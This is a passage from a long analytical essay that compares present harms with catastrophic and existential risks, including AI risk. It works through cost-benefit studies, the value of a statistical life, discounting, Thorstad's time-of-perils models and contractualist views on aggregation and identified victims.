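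Heinzerling found serious problems with the larger claim. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the EPA had never put 79 of those into effect. Tengs later told the Senate that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as entirely unimplemented. Tengs and Graham must have assumed, then, that at least 59 environmental measures were at least partly in place without any rule requiring them. Tengs said that, according to experts the team had interviewed, companies might have adopted some voluntarily. Heinzerling thinks it very unlikely that companies would volunteer for controls this expensive. If they didn't, some of the spending that Tengs and Graham redirected to better uses had never taken place.

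The list also contains duplicates. The controls at phosphorus plants, which Tengs uses as an example of waste, appear five times. Arsenic controls at glass factories appear twice, at $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year, because two analysts reached different estimates. Both entries describe the same controls, so a government could not save money by moving funds from one to the other.

These errors undermine the figure of 60,000 lives, but not the reasoning about the two ministries, which holds wherever the prices are real and the money can be moved. The study also covered only familiar dangers, for which researchers could estimate how many lives each measure saves. Extending the method to a speculative risk requires estimating how far a policy would reduce it, and that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of more than 22, the gap between the two figures for arsenic.

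### Sorting to describe, to administer and to value

Supporters of direct comparison accept sorting dangers into categories to describe or administer them. Epidemiologists learn more by classifying causes of death. Governments need different skills to track asteroids than to inspect factories, and a reserved budget may keep short-term crises from displacing long-term work. Supporters object to giving a death more or less weight because of the category its cause falls into.

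People often move from describing risks to valuing them without noticing. One way to tell which they are doing is to ask whether their priorities would change if the probabilities did. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public arguments about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are more credible threats than an AI takeover and should get resources first. If "more credible" means "more probable", these speakers are comparing the dangers directly and think an AI takeover is unlikely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison when it says that doubts about AI catastrophe may make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

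Two other speakers argued that it is invalid to assign any probability to an AI catastrophe, so better forecasts could not change their minds. Forecasts also make no difference to the hierarchy El Louadi proposes, which ranks observable risks above speculative ones. A danger that nobody has observed stays on the lower level whether its probability is 0.001% or 10%. The hierarchy therefore rests on a value judgment, and a supporter of direct comparison would ask why a 10% chance of everyone dying should rank below every observable harm, however small.

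### If some values cannot share a scale

One answer is that the two sides of the comparison involve different kinds of value. Tengs and Graham counted only years of life, but Heinzerling points out that controls on toxic substances also protect ecosystems and prevent nonfatal illnesses. Many present harms that people attribute to AI, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, are not deaths either. Philosophers call two values *incommensurable* when no common unit measures both.

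Some organizations set an exchange rate between different kinds of benefit anyway. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, estimates that malaria nets prevent the death of one young child for about $7,000. To compare that with a programme that raises incomes, it uses "moral weights", which are numbers for the value of preventing a death relative to doubling someone's consumption. Donors who disagree with a weight can at least see it and argue for another. A critic can reply that assigning a number doesn't prove the two benefits have a relative value to measure.

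Even if the critic is right that some values can't be compared on one scale, it doesn't follow that governments should treat speculative risks separately. Programme A and Programme B both prevent deaths, so an official can compare them without an exchange rate, although one deals with a present harm and the other with extinction. Discrimination in lending and deaths from polluted air are hard to put on one scale, although both are present harms. Incommensurability is therefore a reason to distinguish deaths from injustices, whether or not they have happened yet.

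If no scale ranks fair lending against a lower risk of extinction, neither takes priority, and a rule that always favours one of them needs some other justification.

Officials can also make many comparisons without a common unit. If one policy does better than another on every value, it is the better policy. Where the values conflict, officials can try a range of exchange rates between them and see whether the answer changes. Someone might be unable to choose between ending a discriminatory lending practice and preventing 800 expected deaths, and still be unable to choose if the figure were 801, as one would expect if the two values are incommensurable. But the same person might choose easily if the figure were 800,000 or one, so incommensurability can leave some choices open without ruling out all comparison.

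### Bostrom's rule and its critics

People can also sort dangers in a way that favours catastrophes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *maxipok*, a rule of thumb that people acting for the good of everyone, including future generations, should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, an action counts as better only if it makes such a catastrophe less likely, however much it improves the future in other ways.

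Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticizes the rule from within longtermism. Suppose terrorists will soon be able to build biological weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that they do so this century. A strong world government would eliminate the danger. It would also be more authoritarian and allow less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilization lasts.

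Maxipok recommends the world government, because it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%. To see what the rule leaves out, Forethought divides the effect of an action into two parts:

Effect = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Here P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K is the value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 1 means with the action and 0 means without it. If the future is worth 100 without a world government and nothing after a catastrophe, the first part is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1. The second part is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5, so the world government makes the future worse by 4 overall. It would be worth having only if it removed a danger greater than 5%.

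Bostrom could reply that the rule would do little harm if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best possible or close to worthless, since the only thing worth changing would then be the chance of getting one of the good futures. He has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply in this way. Forethought doubts that they do. For example, groups with different values might divide up the resources of space, and how good the future was would then depend on how much each group controlled.

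The example also depends on the loss being permanent. If the world government fell after a century and civilization lasted another million years, the damage would be trivial next to a 1% chance of losing everything, and maxipok would give the right answer. Forethought argues that a bad arrangement could last because advanced AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely, and considers it reasonably likely that some such arrangement will become permanent this century. That claim is also speculative and has no precedent to support it.

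Forethought proposes giving priority to "grand challenges", which it defines as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This category still has a boundary, but the boundary depends on how much is at stake in those decisions, whether or not extinction is involved. By contrast, El Louadi's hierarchy puts a minor observable harm above a probable catastrophe, and maxipok puts a tiny reduction in existential risk above a large and lasting improvement of another kind.

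### Ordinary risk analysis for AI

The closest thing to direct comparison in the dispute over AI is a proposal to use the methods companies use to manage their own risks. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, observe that risk managers routinely deal with very different dangers at the same time. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the possibility that its whole business model will later fail, and a competent board would not make its executives choose which of these is the real problem.

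Sætra and Danaher suggest placing all AI risks in one *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. In their tentative version, human extinction through runaway AI has low likelihood and very high impact. They rate bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact, and the environmental effects of data centres as very likely with low or medium impact.

They add two principles from professional risk management. *Proportionality* means the effort put into managing a risk should match its level. *Alignment* means managers should look at the risks as a whole and make sure the responses fit together. A manager can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. Someone could accept that extinction through AI is possible and tolerate the risk for now, which is a more precise position than calling it a distraction.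 Those who called for a pause in AI development in 2023 were asking companies to terminate the activity, at least temporarily.

But a risk matrix is a crude form of direct comparison. "Very high impact" could mean five million deaths or eight billion, and "low likelihood" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Two dangers in the same cell could therefore differ in expected harm by a factor of 16 million, so the matrix can reproduce the insensitivity to scale that the bird study found. It also ranks dangers rather than policies. Risk managers separately ask how much further each danger could be controlled, and a government would need to know that before dividing a budget.

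Some critics reject direct comparison altogether because they regard choosing which risks to list, and claiming to measure them objectively, as political acts that favour whoever defines the risks. The linguist Emily Bender argues that people who warn of extinction are not natural allies of those working on present harms, and sees their warnings as a distraction tactic. Sætra and Danaher concede that these critics are unlikely to agree on a matrix. They recommend separating the question of how serious a particular risk is from the question of what political effects follow from talking about it. Someone could believe that warnings of extinction serve the AI companies' interests and still want to know whether the warnings are true.

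Researchers have since asked a single group of experts to assess a wide range of AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured survey of expert judgement, with 272 participants. They rated each risk's severity on a five-point scale and estimated its chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. False information, which critics of extinction warnings usually count as a present harm, received an average severity of 3.44 and a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. The experts also rated the risks in a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", but the study described it so briefly that they may have imagined different policies, which makes the difference between the two sets of ratings hard to interpret.

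## How large the loss is, with and without future generations

Comparing a catastrophe directly with present harms requires deciding whose losses to count. Economists often start with people who are already alive, because almost everyone agrees that their deaths matter. If never being born is also a loss, including people who might be born later could multiply the total by ten or by many billions, depending on how long humanity would otherwise last.

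### A cost-benefit test for the United States

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should pay for a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They put the risk of at least one of these in the next decade at 1.85%, based on Ord's estimates for the century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

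A global catastrophe in their sense kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people. If the chance of one in the next decade is 1.85%, an average American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9 of that, or 1.03%. Some people will die of other causes first, which lowers the figure to about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash. Spreading the risk evenly over the century is a simplification. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years would assign much more of it to this decade.

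Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list add up to $320 billion. About $300 billion of that would fund biological defenses, such as prototype vaccines and a network that monitors waste water for unfamiliar pathogens. Reducing the risks from nuclear weapons and from AI would account for up to $10 billion each.

They assume that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. They do not derive this number from evidence about the individual measures, but they consider it a low bar. In 1,000 possible versions of the coming decade, the package would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one. The test then runs as follows:

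1. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value of a statistical life that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and analysts discount it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

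The benefit exceeds the cost even with cautious assumptions at every step. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley prefer to assume a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, which together give a benefit of about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

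On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Most of the spending could be justified without guessing whether it would achieve that, because it would also help against ordinary pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost. Shulman and Thornley think such a reduction is easily achievable, though they do not demonstrate it. The remaining $20 billion, for nuclear weapons and AI, would break even on the cautious assumptions if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 32,000.

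### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the size of the risk instead of a list of measures. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, about $85,000, but spending it would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time by giving up 5% to 10% of their income each year.

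Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans cut their economic activity by about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from advanced AI at least that high. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. People could also protect themselves from the virus by staying at home, but they can't protect themselves individually from an extinction risk.

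To find the best level of spending, Jones needs to know how well it works, and assumes an answer. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. No amount of money can remove half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and a second year's GDP half of what remained:

Remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^Y

Here Y is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, so Y is 1.58 and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. If a year's GDP removed only a fifth of the removable risk, the best share would be 7.2%. If mitigation were five times less effective than in the baseline, or the initial risk were 0.1%, the country should spend nothing. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP but was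 zero in a third of them.

These shares are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 that Jones started from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In return, the chance of extinction would fall by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the cost of mitigation in ten-year periods but sets the value of a life at 180 times *annual* consumption, which makes lives count for about ten times too much.

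With matching units, the baseline assumptions would not justify any spending. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and reduces risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce risk the most, return only about 40 cents each.

The case for spending therefore depends on whether mitigation works better than Jones assumes. Shulman and Thornley assume that spending $400 billion, about 1.4% of annual US GDP, would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Under Jones's baseline, the same money would reduce risk by about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. Neither assumption comes from measured results. They also cover different risks, since Jones considers only AI and most of Shulman and Thornley's spending goes to biosecurity.

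In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how high a p(doom), the probability that AI wipes out humanity, would be worth accepting for faster growth. They imagine a planner choosing for everyone between two worlds. Without transformative AI, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. With it, growth reaches 30%, but there is some chance that everyone dies at once.

| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
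|---|---|
| Slowly (risk aversion of 1) | 45% |
| Faster (1.5, their baseline) | 0.28% |
| Faster still (2) | 0.001% |

In the first row, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so a vastly richer future can compensate for a large risk. In the other two rows, well-being has a ceiling, and people today are already close enough to it that more consumption adds little. The tolerable risk varies by a factor of about 40,000, although the growth rates and the deaths are the same in every row.

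Growiec and Prettner also find that, even with the lowest of these three levels of risk aversion, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in that scenario grows by 30% a year, so the sacrifice would set people back only about seven years. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how much of today's income anyone should give up, although it is far higher than anything Jones proposes.

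### Whether the price of a small risk fits a large one

The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks, and the risk reduction Shulman and Thornley consider is close to that size. Their package costs about $121 per American per year and lowers the yearly risk of death by 5.5 in 100,000. At the price in EPA's illustration, people would pay $550 for that reduction.

Multiplying the same price by a large risk is harder to defend. It implies that people would pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance of death, but most people do not have $5 million. People must give up more important things to pay for each further reduction in risk, so they cannot keep paying the same rate. Jones's model allows for this by making each remaining dollar more valuable as consumption falls.

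Changing the dollar value placed on a year of healthy life can also reverse the result. Some health economists use $100,000, which makes Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the benefit $412 billion, just above the cost. At $50,000, a figure American analysts often cite for medical treatments, the benefit would be half as large and would no longer cover the package's cost.

The usual price put on a life might also be too low for extinction. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because when one person dies, their children and other relatives usually survive. Evolution may therefore have made people more averse to dangers that strike everyone at once, but studies of risky jobs would not detect this extra aversion.

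### Bed nets for the same money

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million for each expected American death it prevents. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) cites a 2021 GiveWell estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Using GiveWell's $7,000 figure instead would hardly change the comparison.

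Counting only Americans exaggerates the gap, because a global catastrophe would kill people everywhere. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points prevents at least 5 million expected deaths worldwide, at a cost of $80,000 per death. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000. Bed nets, at $5,000 per life saved, would still save between 3 and 16 times as many lives per dollar.

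Nobody could spend $400 billion on nets at that price, since malaria kills fewer than a million people a year. But a government that valued all living people equally would probably buy the nets first. Parts of the catastrophe package might still be as cost-effective as nets. The $10 billion for AI would be if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 2,500. The package does well on the US government's test partly because the government ordinarily counts benefits to Americans and largely leaves out the children whom the nets would save.

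### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman described a situation in which expected harm has no finite value. His "dismal theorem", which concerned climate change, assumes that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach destitution, and that the probabilities of ever worse outcomes shrink slowly, which statisticians call a fat tail.

In a simplified version, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level. The chance of the first such fall is 1 in 1,000, and each further fall is ten times less likely than the one before. Multiplying value by probability gives 0.1 for the first fall, 1 for the second, 10 for the third and so on. The total grows without limit, so a society that followed the calculation would give up almost everything for a little insurance. If each further fall were instead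 1,000 times less likely than the one before, the terms would shrink and the total would be finite.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result depends on treating near-destitution as infinitely bad. People regularly accept small chances of death for modest benefits, as when they drive to a cheaper shop, so they do not place infinite value on survival. Once an analyst limits the possible loss, the total becomes finite. The limit can be based on the value of a statistical life, though Weitzman recognized that the answer would then depend on where the limit is set. At $10 million each, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and lowering their probability by one in a million would be worth $80 billion. That is a large benefit, but it does not automatically outweigh every present harm. It is also hard to estimate how quickly the probabilities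 shrink as outcomes get worse, because no such event has ever happened.

### Adding people who do not yet exist

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference lay between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would end human history.

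With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. For someone who counts only people now living, the first step is 99 times as bad as the second. But if extinction also prevents about 8 billion worthwhile future lives, and those lives count equally, the second step is worse. Parfit's ranking therefore does not depend on humanity lasting millions of years.

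In *The economics of human extinction*, a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh discusses the disagreement over whether it is a loss if future people never exist. On the *total view*, an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being, so creating a happy person is a gain. On *person-affecting views*, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and a person who never exists loses nothing. Extinction is terrible on both, but person-affecting views limit the loss roughly to what the people killed would lose.

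Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no moral value. He notes that parents imagine their great-great-grandchildren and citizens talk about being good ancestors. These attitudes show that people care about the future, though they could also come from what the future's existence means to people alive now. The total view has its own difficulty, because it implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

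Leigh calls extinction a "distinct economic category" because nobody recovers from it. He expresses this in a standard formula for social welfare, which adds up well-being over all future time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c) × S dt

Here u(c) is the well-being people get from consumption at time t, and ρ is the discount rate on future well-being. S equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. Consumption falls in a depression or a war and later recovers, but S stays at 0 after extinction.

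Although Leigh says that extinction differs in kind from other disasters, the formula places it on the same scale as every other loss, so a long enough depression would outweigh a small enough chance of extinction. Leigh also relies on the value of a statistical life and cites Jones's figure of about 8% of GDP, calling it the baseline although it is the average of the simulations. Comparing extinction directly with other losses leads him to propose that governments judge a new technology by its effect on humanity's yearly risk of extinction as well as on output.

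The discount rate ρ largely determines how much the distant future adds to the loss. At 5% a year, one life now counts as much as 131 lives a century from now. Leigh accepts such rates for income but shares Heinzerling's doubts about applying them to lives.

Even someone who gives future lives full weight should allow for the possibility that those lives will never happen. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

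### How future risk shrinks the future

Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that Earth could support 10 quadrillion future lives even if humanity never left it. Lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad asks what happens to this argument if later centuries are dangerous too.

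He begins with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and humanity has the same chance, r, of going extinct in each century. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future has no fixed end, but all of it is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

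Now suppose that people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gains this century's value and then faces the same prospects as before, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The expected gain is therefore:

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

If the risk is the same in every century, the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, as is halving a 2% risk, because a higher risk allows a larger reduction but leaves a shorter expected future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth just one century, because the survivors face the same risk in the next.

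The value of one century, v, is still large. If 10 billion people live through it, v is a trillion life-years, and removing a tenth of a 20% risk would save 100 billion life-years in expectation. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, with an average of 40 years left, the same reduction would save 6.4 billion. Including future people makes the benefit about 16 times as large in this case, which is far short of Bostrom's claim. The reduction he considers, one-millionth of one percentage point, would be worth about 500 lives of 100 years each.

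Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. With the present risk at 20%, removing a tenth of it has the following values:

| Assumption | Value, in centuries like this one |
|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.1 |
| Each later century is worth more, in proportion to how far off it is | 0.5 |
| The value of later centuries grows with the square of that distance | 4.5 |
| The action lowers risk by a tenth in every century | 0.56 |
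| Risk falls to 0.1% per century after ten centuries | 2.8 |
| Risk falls to 0.1% per century after two centuries | 16 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries | 160 |

The largest values depend on what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety, and on that period ending soon. If it lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, and the value falls back to 0.1 even if the later risk is tiny.

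The same reasoning can affect estimates for particular programmes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion investment that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. Assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years, they estimated in one model that it would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. With a 1% risk per century, the original estimate hardly changes.

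### Whether the danger will last

The main dispute is therefore whether extinction risk will remain high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, distinguishes dangers that continue from dangers that humanity passes through once. Nuclear war could happen in any year as long as the weapons exist. The reply treats superintelligent AI differently because people may survive its arrival and then face much less risk from it, or it may turn out to be impossible.

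The reply also objects to using a single rate when nobody knows the right one. If Stern's 0.1% a year and a rate ten times lower are equally credible, the average chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, almost all of it from the lower rate. Likewise, someone who gives only a 10% probability to the last row of Thorstad's table, and the rest to the simple model, should value the action at about 16 centuries. The reply puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, which its author calls a subjective judgement. If the chance were one in a billion, the argument would depend on whether such tiny probabilities should count at all.

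A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that societies can be expected to become safer as they grow richer, because they have more to lose and can spend more on protecting it. Thorstad discusses a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner that reaches a similar conclusion. He objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the largest risks come from new technology, including technology meant to make people safer. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Thorstad adds that countries tend to leave one another to pay for global safety. He does not assess the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, which many of his opponents consider the most likely route to safety.

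### What a democracy would accept

If the time of perils is real and short, the total view can justify almost any sacrifice by the living. This is why Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that accepted it might pay scientists large salaries to abandon slightly risky research. It might also build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilization. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this. Their objection is about what voters would tolerate, so someone could accept it and still believe that future lives matter as much as present ones.

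Shulman and Thornley argue that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that also counted future generations. It would already fund the cheapest and most effective measures because they protect living people too, and later measures would have less risk left to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and then a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point of risk. If a detection network has already halved the second chance, the same research removes only a quarter of a point.

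The argument is weaker if the most effective measure is also very expensive. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, the planner would forgo transformative AI altogether, along with the enormous growth it promised, if its risk of immediate extinction exceeded 0.28%. Whether a government should do the same could depend heavily on how it weighs future generations.

Some measures help mainly people who do not yet exist. A refuge might let a few thousand survivors rebuild after a disaster, but it would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would base spending on such projects on what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. American agencies have occasionally done this, as when the Justice Department considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year for future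 generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough to build extensive refuges.

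## Whether people harmed now have a stronger claim

A collapse has trapped a miner underground, and the miner will die unless the mine's owner pays for an expensive rescue. Spending the same money on safety could instead lower the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of the 100 other people who work there. The case comes from the philosopher Johann Frick, whose argument Rüger (2018) examines in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

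The safety work would prevent two expected deaths and the rescue only one, but many people would still rescue the miner. The *rule of rescue* is the principle that people should save an identified person from imminent death even when the money would save more lives elsewhere. If the rule is sound, victims of present harms might have a stronger claim than people a catastrophe could kill.

### Experiments on identified victims

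In 1987 a small child named Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent her family more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003) suggest in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that the money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. But donors knew Jessica's name and age, so they may have responded to those details rather than to the mere fact that there was a particular victim.

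Small and Loewenstein therefore ran two experiments that did not tell donors whom they were helping. In the first, 76 students each received $10 in tokens, and half the players in each session then lost the money in a card draw. Those who kept theirs could share it with a player who had lost. Some drew that player's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. Those who drew before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew afterwards gave $2.12, although nobody ever learned who the recipient was.

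The second experiment took place in airports and shopping centres around Pittsburgh. The researchers paid 234 people $5 each to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter asking for donations towards a house for one of four needy families. People gave an average of $2.93 when the letter said that the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 when it said that the charity would choose later.

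In a better-known experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (*Sympathy and callousness*, 2006) asked 121 people to give to a hunger charity. Those who saw a photograph and short description of one little girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.17. The researchers explained this effect to half of the participants beforehand, hoping to make them more consistent. In that group, donations to the girl fell to $1.36, while donations in response to the statistics barely changed, at $1.26.

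Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the photograph experiment, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), identifying a victim made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. These tests do not repeat the subtler design of 2003, in which the only difference was whether someone had already picked the recipient. But the evidence for that effect is thin too, because the 2003 samples were small and the Pittsburgh result was barely statistically significant.

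A defender of the rule of rescue needs a moral argument, because even a large and reliable effect would not show that people ought to favour identified victims. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so their results cannot show whether people give too much to the girl or too little to the others. A failed replication would not refute the rule either, since people could have a duty that most of them do not feel.

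### Comparing claims one at a time

The most developed argument comes from contractualists, who require a policy to be justifiable to each person it affects. In the best-known example from T. M. Scanlon, the philosopher who set out the theory in 1998, a technician in a television station is touching exposed wires and suffering painful shocks. The only way to stop the shocks is to interrupt the World Cup final broadcast for ten minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, and for a large enough audience their combined annoyance might outweigh the technician's pain. Contractualists would stop the broadcast however many people were watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the technician's.

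Contractualists refuse to add up the viewers' complaints because nobody experiences the total. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote that when two people in a room each have a toothache, one can say there is twice as much pain in the room, but neither person is suffering twice as much.

The number of people harmed can still matter. If a rescuer can save either one person or two others from death, most contractualists would save the two, because saving the one would treat the second person in the pair as if they were not there. Some go further and let slightly smaller harms add up, so that saving ten people from paralysis of all four limbs could outweigh saving one from death. On these *partially aggregative* views, a harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough in comparison. Paralysis counts against death, but a paper cut does not, even if a billion people would suffer one.

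### Judging by chances or by outcomes

Scanlon's technician is certain to suffer, but most policies only change people's chances of being harmed, and contractualists disagree about how strong a claim a chance of harm creates. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran, 2022) illustrates the disagreement with a case involving five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five. Five healthy people could instead take one dose each as a vaccine. Without the vaccine, exactly one of them will catch the disease and die, but nobody knows which one.

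*Ex ante* contractualists judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. Bernard's chance of death would fall by nearly 100 percentage points and each of the others' by 20, so he has by far the strongest claim. *Ex post* contractualists judge a policy by the outcomes people could end up with, whoever those people turn out to be. Someone in the group of five will die without the vaccine, and that person's complaint is as strong as Bernard's.

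Frick defends the ex ante version with a case about a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second 9.99. Any parent would choose the second for their own child. Ex post contractualists have to choose the first, because the second is almost certain to leave about 1,000 children dead, each with a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have.

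Frick's approach supports rescuing the trapped miner, who faces certain death, whereas the safety work would lower the risk to each of the 100 other workers by only two percentage points. With 1,000 workers, the safety work would prevent 20 expected deaths, but each worker's claim would be just as weak, so the approach would still favor the rescue. Frick concedes that ex ante contractualism "goes too far" here and proposes that officials also consider the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory gives little guidance if it borrows from its rival whenever its own answer is unwelcome.

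Rüger also argues that the ex ante version makes too much depend on what people happen to know. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the weaker box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages with a minor but permanent disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the weaker box, contractualists of both kinds would protect her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weaker one. If the disfigurement lowers a life's value from 10 to 9.5, every hostage then has better prospects if the villain shoots at the weaker box (an expected value of 9.62) than at the others (9.52). An ex ante contractualist would therefore let the person inside die, even though the death would be just as bad for that person as it would be if the boxes were transparent.

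### Catastrophes and bed nets

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a philanthropist who can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI disaster that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. This would prevent 50 expected deaths, five times as many as the treatment. But it would reduce each citizen's risk by only 1 in 2 million, so ex ante contractualists would treat the patients.

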